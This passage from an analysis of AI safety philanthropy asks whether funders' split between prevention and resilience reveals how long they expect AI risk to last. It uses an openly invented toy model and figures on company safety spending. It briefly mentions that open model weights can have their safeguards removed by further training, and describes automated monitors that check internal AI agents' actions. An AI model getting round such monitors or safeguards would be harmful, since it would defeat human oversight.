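Schmidt Sciences also writes that society will be able to use increasingly capable AI safely "if behavior reliably and predictably generalizes to novel contexts". This could describe how the danger ends, or it could describe AI that is safe only under constant supervision. Schmidt Sciences doesn't explain which it means.

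The Schmidt Sciences programme's grants don't depend on how long AI risk will last. It offers up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million for larger ones, both for one to three years. It prefers ambitious projects in the larger group, but sets no separate budget for oversight.

### Other private funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) announcement of its 2026 round gives no date for the arrival of very capable AI. SFF describes its mission as supporting "the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life", which doesn't indicate how long AI will threaten it.

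SFF's self-enhancement round, which is meant to help people keep pace with AI, gives a stronger hint about how long SFF expects the risk to last. People would have to keep pace for as long as AI improves, so SFF may think that AI will threaten to replace them for that long. Or it may hope that enhanced people would eventually be secure.

The budget for this round is the closest any of these funders comes to putting a sum on a view about how long AI risk will last. But SFF gives another reason for the themed rounds, which is to support a wider range of organisations. Jaan Tallinn's interest in limits on computing power doesn't settle how long he expects the risk to last either, since a government could impose a limit for five years or permanently.

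Longview Philanthropy advises people who give more than $1 million a year. Its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* describes Longview's focus as challenges that could transform the world "in the decades ahead, with lasting impact for centuries to come". The centuries refer to the consequences, and the danger itself might be much shorter. Zach Freitas-Groff, one of Longview's AI programme officers, works partly on "promoting a better future after the development of transformative AI", but Longview doesn't state how long that period would be dangerous. Its *Frontier AI Fund* lists "urgent opportunities" among the things the fund can support, but doesn't forecast when transformative AI will arrive or how long the danger will last.

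The closure of two funds doesn't suggest that their managers think AI risk is about to end. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* announces the end of that fund, which had given more than $3.5 million with the help of over 2,000 donors, but Longview still has its Frontier AI Fund. The other is EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund, but EA Funds is opening a new fund for transformative AI.

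In announcing its new fund, EA Funds writes about making the "AI transition" go well. A transition has an end, but the danger could continue after it. EA Funds is also open to proposals on flourishing futures and digital sentience, although it expects them to be "a small minority of grants". Funders rarely indicate how much they will spend on questions that reach beyond the transition. However, EA Funds lists these topics as going "beyond catastrophic risk", so their small share is weak evidence of how long it expects the risk to last.

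### The stated views compared

A funder's silence about how long the danger will last is stronger evidence in some documents than in others. The British institute and Schmidt Sciences had little reason to discuss it in their calls for proposals, which exist to attract applicants. Coefficient Giving's post and letter explain its strategy, and both discuss arrival at length. Coefficient Giving would probably have mentioned a view about duration there if it had played a large part in that strategy.

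In the documents discussed here, no funder explains its split between prevention and resilience by how long it expects AI risk to last. Coefficient Giving's special team is the clearest example of a forecast affecting what a funder does, but that forecast is about arrival rather than duration.

| Funder or programme | Stated view on arrival | Stated view on duration | Effect on allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
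| OpenAI Foundation | AI will "eventually surpass" human-level intelligence; no date | Permanent work, which implies a lasting risk | None stated; it chose areas for near-term risks |
| Coefficient Giving | Possibly within a few years | None | Arrival: a special team, with no published budget. Duration: none |
| UK systemic grants | Rapid progress possible; much wider adoption in two to five years | None | Adoption forecast probably influenced topics; no stated effect on the budget |
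| Alignment Project | No date | No official view; Irving thinks monitoring would still matter after success | None stated |
| Schmidt Sciences | No date | Oversight must keep up with AI indefinitely, which implies a lasting need | None stated |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | No date | None stated; people need to "keep pace with AI" | Possibly the $2m–4m self-enhancement round |
| Longview Philanthropy | No date | None | One officer works partly on the period after arrival; no sum given |

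## Whether a spending split can reveal a belief about duration

Since funders rarely say how long they expect AI risk to last, an observer might try to work it out from what they pay for. Economists often infer what people want or expect from what they buy, a method known as revealed preference. Applied to AI safety, the argument has three premises:

1. The longer AI risk lasts, the better resilience is as a use of money compared with prevention.
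2. Funders spend according to their beliefs.
3. Nothing except beliefs about duration explains how they divide their money.

If all three premises are true, a funder that gives little to resilience must expect the danger to be short. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave resilience at most 15% of their combined money in 2025, so the argument implies that both expect the danger to pass fairly soon. The conclusion follows from the premises, but longer danger favours resilience only under certain conditions, and the other two premises are mostly false.

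### Why limits on AI may weaken with time

Bernardi and colleagues give the main reason to link duration with resilience. They argue that limits on AI capabilities get harder to maintain as training gets cheaper. In 2020, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

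If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $100,000 six years later. A rule for everyone able to train such a model would cover a few large companies at first, then small firms and university groups, and eventually perhaps individuals. Bernardi and colleagues think policing them all would be impractical and undesirable.

Publishing a model's weights can undermine limits even faster. Nobody can recall the weights once they are downloaded, and Bengio and colleagues explain that malicious users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. In February 2026 they estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October.

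The argument is weaker for limits that apply only to the most capable models at any given time. Leading models still cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so few organisations would have to comply. Bernardi and colleagues accept that such limits may remain feasible, but would still want adaptation alongside them. A capability that was at the frontier last year can still be dangerous once the limit applies only to newer models.

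The argument is also weaker for alignment research, which receives much of the prevention money. A better training method doesn't stop working when training gets cheaper, and small developers can copy it. But it only helps if developers want to use it. The French company Mistral, for example, has released some model weights without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own moderation.

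Weaker limits may also take time to cause more harm. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced cyber incidents. But three months is a short period, and a survey of individuals could easily miss attacks on companies or infrastructure.

### A simple model

A simple model shows how much depends on the rate at which prevention loses its effect. It doesn't come from any published source, and the numbers are invented. A funder can spend a fixed sum on either prevention or resilience, under these assumptions:

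- The danger lasts T years. In each of them there is a 2% chance (p) of an AI-related shock that causes a loss of 100 (L), so the expected loss is 2 a year.
- Prevention initially cuts the chance of a shock by 30% (a). The effect fades at a rate of 0.2 a year (d), which means it halves about every three and a half years.
- Resilience cuts the loss from each shock by 10% (b), but only after three years of building (m). It doesn't fade.

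Prevention therefore starts by saving 0.6 a year, and the saving shrinks from then on. Resilience saves nothing for three years and 0.2 a year afterwards. Adding up the savings over the whole period gives:

loss averted by prevention = pLa(1 − e^(−dT)) / d

loss averted by resilience = pLb(T − m), if T is at least m

If the danger lasts five years, prevention averts a loss of 1.9 and resilience 0.4. If it lasts 30 years, prevention averts 3.0 and resilience 5.4. Resilience overtakes prevention after about 17.5 years, when each has averted 2.9. Prevention can never avert more than 3.0 (pLa/d), while resilience keeps adding 0.2 a year. A funder who believed these numbers would choose prevention for a ten-year danger and resilience for a permanent one, as the argument requires.

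However, changing one number can move the crossing point by decades or remove it altogether.

| Assumptions | Prevention, 5 years | Resilience, 5 years | Prevention, 30 years | Resilience, 30 years | Resilience overtakes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 17.5 years |
| Resilience cuts losses by 5% | 1.9 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 33 years |
| Prevention doesn't fade | 3.0 | 0.4 | 18.0 | 5.4 | Never |
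| Prevention halves every 6.5 months | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 5.3 years |
| Resilience can't reduce the loss | 1.9 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | Never |

If resilience cuts losses by only 5%, prevention is still slightly better over 30 years. If the effect of prevention doesn't fade, prevention is better over any length of time. A funder who thinks alignment research will stay useful could therefore expect permanent danger and still spend everything on prevention.

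The inference can also fail for a funder that spends heavily on resilience. The 6.5 months in the table is Epoch AI's gap in cyber capabilities, used here as the time a limit takes to lose half its effect. This use is crude because a developer can put new limits on each new model. But a funder that thought limits faded that quickly would choose resilience even for a danger lasting only six years.

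The last row covers losses from which nobody recovers. Its zero for resilience is an extreme case, because some resilience measures, such as DNA synthesis screening, could still make such a loss less likely. If half of the expected loss were irrecoverable and resilience did nothing about that half, it would cut the total by 5% instead of 10%, and the crossing point would again be 33 years.

Irrecoverable losses also make late benefits less valuable. If the chance of a shock is 2% a year, the chance of getting through 30 years without one is only about 55%. If recovery from the first shock would be impossible, defences that become useful in year 25 may never be used.

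In the model, the funder must choose one option, but real funders usually divide their money because the tenth grant in a field tends to achieve less than the first. The best split therefore also depends on how quickly returns fall and on what others have already funded. A reader would need to know both to infer a funder's belief about duration from the split.

### Whether funders act on their beliefs

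Even a funder with a firm view about duration may not spend accordingly. Bengio and colleagues point out that the benefits of resilience are spread across society, which can lead each organisation to invest too little. A bank that expects 50 years of AI-enabled attacks will protect its own systems, but it has little reason to pay for a water company's defences. AI developers too have limited incentive to invest in resilience, because they bear only part of the cost of the harm their products could do.

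Competition can have the same effect on prevention. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026), Anthropic's draft prospectus for its planned share sale warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that Anthropic needs frequent releases to stay competitive.

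Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic expects that its measurements would change if AI companies coordinated on the pace of development, so it might spend differently without changing its mind about the risk.

Foundations have no such competitors, but their spending combines the beliefs of many people. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. If one grantmaker expects the danger to be brief and another expects it to be permanent, the foundation's overall split depends on how much money each recommends, and it may not match anyone's view of how long the danger will last.

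### What AI companies already spend on safety

Foundations' funding choices may also depend on how much prevention work AI companies fund themselves. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that is about $356 million, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2025.

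The estimate could easily be far off. One week may not be typical of six months, and some internal use has nothing to do with developing AI. However, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers its figure conservative. The company also calls computing power an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on people than on computers. The prospectus doesn't disclose what Anthropic spends on safety research, so there is no official total to check the estimate against.

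Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports OpenAI's figure for the extra computing that its new monitoring requires. This isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6%, because an overhead is measured against the computing used by the monitored work, not against all research computing. Anthropic also monitors its own AI agents. According to Mint, about 30,000 of them were at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect, blocking roughly one decision in 47,000.

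How a foundation divides its money depends on whether it thinks companies are doing enough prevention. If it thinks they are, it can leave prevention to them and fund resilience, even if it expects the danger to be short-lived, while a foundation that thinks they aren't has reason to pay for more prevention, even if it expects the danger to be permanent.

Olson (2026) argues in a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that companies do too little. She writes that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside the money for making systems more powerful. Anthropic's 6% of research computing is more than a rounding error, but it leaves 94% for other work. Outside researchers can also independently check a company's claims about its own models, which its employees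 can't do, however many it has.

Companies also pay for some resilience. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with governments to study economic changes and AI's effects on society. Much of this probably belongs on the separate line for helping workers. The $200 million is also a commitment, while the $356 million is an estimate of money already spent, so the two figures can't be combined into a split for Anthropic.

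### Staff, mandates and donors' histories

The number of grantmakers can affect the split because some kinds of work take more staff time per dollar. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. It could give $160 million to the alignment organisation Resolution in a single grant, but giving the same amount to hospitals and water companies in grants of $250,000 would take 640 grants. A regranting organisation could make those smaller grants instead, if a suitable one existed. Until one does, a funder short of staff has a reason to prefer fields whose organisations can take very large grants.

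Coefficient Giving also helps create more organisations of this kind. Its Project Tailwind looks for people who want to start ambitious AI safety projects, and the funder thinks many suitable founders work at leading AI companies. Someone who has spent five years training models is more likely to start an alignment group than to start a company that makes hospital generators. The new groups will be ready for grants in later years, which could keep the split tilted towards prevention even if the funder's beliefs changed.

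A shortage of projects doesn't explain every split, however, since both of Britain's grant programmes turned away most of their applicants.

Legal duties may shape a public agency's spending more than anyone's beliefs do. CISA's job is cyber defence, so its money goes to resilience whatever its director thinks about duration. NIST, the US standards agency, is better suited to testing AI models than to stockpiling vaccines.

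The OpenAI Foundation has a much looser mandate, since its mission for AI to benefit "all of humanity" could justify grants for almost anything. But WTOP News reports that an October 2025 agreement with regulators left the non-profit's board in charge of OpenAI's business. The board can therefore pursue prevention without making a grant, for example by having the company delay a model. For that reason alone, it might spend most of its grant money on resilience.

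This makes the foundation's grants a poor guide to its priorities. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, made a related point to WTOP, cautioning that the non-profit's tax forms were not well suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities served its charitable mission.

The foundation's history could also explain its spending split. The non-profit's reported expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit business. The non-profit's few AI safety grants in 2024 were mostly or entirely for prevention. In October 2025, when OpenAI's restructuring made the foundation rich, it named AI resilience and health as priorities, according to Observer.

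A change in belief about duration could explain the new priorities, but so could the foundation's new wealth or the financial motive that its critics suspect. A temporary board had also just advised the foundation to consult communities about how AI was affecting them. People there are probably more likely to ask for help with jobs and schools than for alignment research.

### How well resilience measures work

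Doubt about whether resilience works is probably the best alternative explanation for its small share of spending. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, but methods for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little evidence on how well most measures work against AI-related harm. A media literacy course that works in one country may also fail in another with different languages, incomes or institutions.

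One measure can depend on others the funder hasn't paid for. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work, so flights were still late. Better backup systems at the airports wouldn't have prevented those delays. Some defences could also help attackers. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

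It is also hard to tell afterwards how much a grant has improved resilience. Gandhi and colleagues explain that researchers struggle to decide how to weight indicators of resilience because they have little data on past shocks. For Australia, they found a useful international index for biological risks but no cybersecurity index with enough detail. An alignment researcher can at least test a new method on a model, although the test may not predict how future models will behave.

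In the simple model, this uncertainty has the same effect as making resilience less effective. Suppose a funder thinks resilience is equally likely to cut losses by 10% or not at all. The expected reduction is 5%, so prevention is the better choice if the danger lasts less than about 33 years. The funder could therefore expect the danger to last a generation and still spend nothing on resilience.

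Supporters of resilience can reply that untested measures need money early because they are slow to build, and that nobody will find out which ones work until someone pays for trials. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking took decades to put in place after people widely understood the harm. A similar delay with AI could allow irreversible damage. For example, they warn that mass job losses could destabilize society, which would be harder to fix than the early stages of automation.

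Bernardi and colleagues therefore want governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for adaptation in time. They describe one example, in which two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks because the agencies expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread.

The reply is convincing, and the model shows why it matters most if the danger lasts a long time. Suppose half of the possible resilience measures cut losses by 10% and the rest do nothing, and a year of cheap trials would show which ones work. Over 30 years, funding measures without testing them averts a loss of 2.7, while testing first and funding only those that work averts 5.2, despite the year of delay. Over five years, both approaches avert 0.2, so testing first has no benefit.

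A funder who ran trials before building national stockpiles would spend little on resilience at first and much more later, because trials cost less. A small share now could therefore be the start of a plan for a very long danger, and an observer who saw only the first year of that plan would misjudge how long the funder expected the danger to last. Britain's systemic grants were supposed to start small and grow, although their second phase doesn't seem to have opened.

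### What would be better evidence

The split is still evidence about a funder's beliefs, but it is weak. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a funder expects the danger to be short. Suppose also that 80% of funders who expect a short danger would spend little on resilience, as would 60% of those who expect a long one. Learning that the funder spends little on resilience then raises the observer's estimate from 50% to only 57%. The more reasons funders who expect a long danger have to spend little on resilience, such as a shortage of staff or doubts about the measures, the closer that 60% gets to 80% and the less the observer learns.

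We would learn more from a split that changed soon after a funder announced a new view about duration. Coefficient Giving provides a rough test of this kind, but for a view about when transformative AI will arrive. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking says he now expects it sooner than he used to, yet biosecurity's share of the two budgets hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. His new view may have affected total spending more than the split.

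Even for arrival, other changes confound the test. Coefficient Giving also changed who led this grantmaking, sped up its approvals and began preparing for new donors, so an unchanged share could result from several changes cancelling out. A proper test would need a dated statement about duration, and ideally a comparison with a similar funder that hadn't changed its mind.

The length of grants could also help show how long a funder expects the danger to last, but most grants are too short. Coefficient Giving's two-year grant for Redwood Research and three-year grant for Epoch AI fit either a short or a long danger, because a funder can renew them, and Epoch AI's grant is itself a renewal. A 20-year contract to replace respirators as they expire would be much better evidence that a funder expected a long danger, as would an endowment for maintaining defences if the funder gave that expectation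 as the reason. A foundation's plan to close in 2035 because it expected AI to be safe by then would be equally clear evidence of the opposite view.

Asking the decision-makers would be easier than waiting for such grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators already estimate how valuable further funding would be for each applicant. If they also estimated the chance that AI would still be dangerous in 2060, the fund could check whether those who gave higher odds also gave higher scores to groups working on resilience. Evaluators on the same panel consider the same applicants and the same budget, so differences in mandate, staffing or the supply of projects couldn't explain the result. The 2025 round had only twelve evaluators, though, so the fund would need to repeat this over several rounds.
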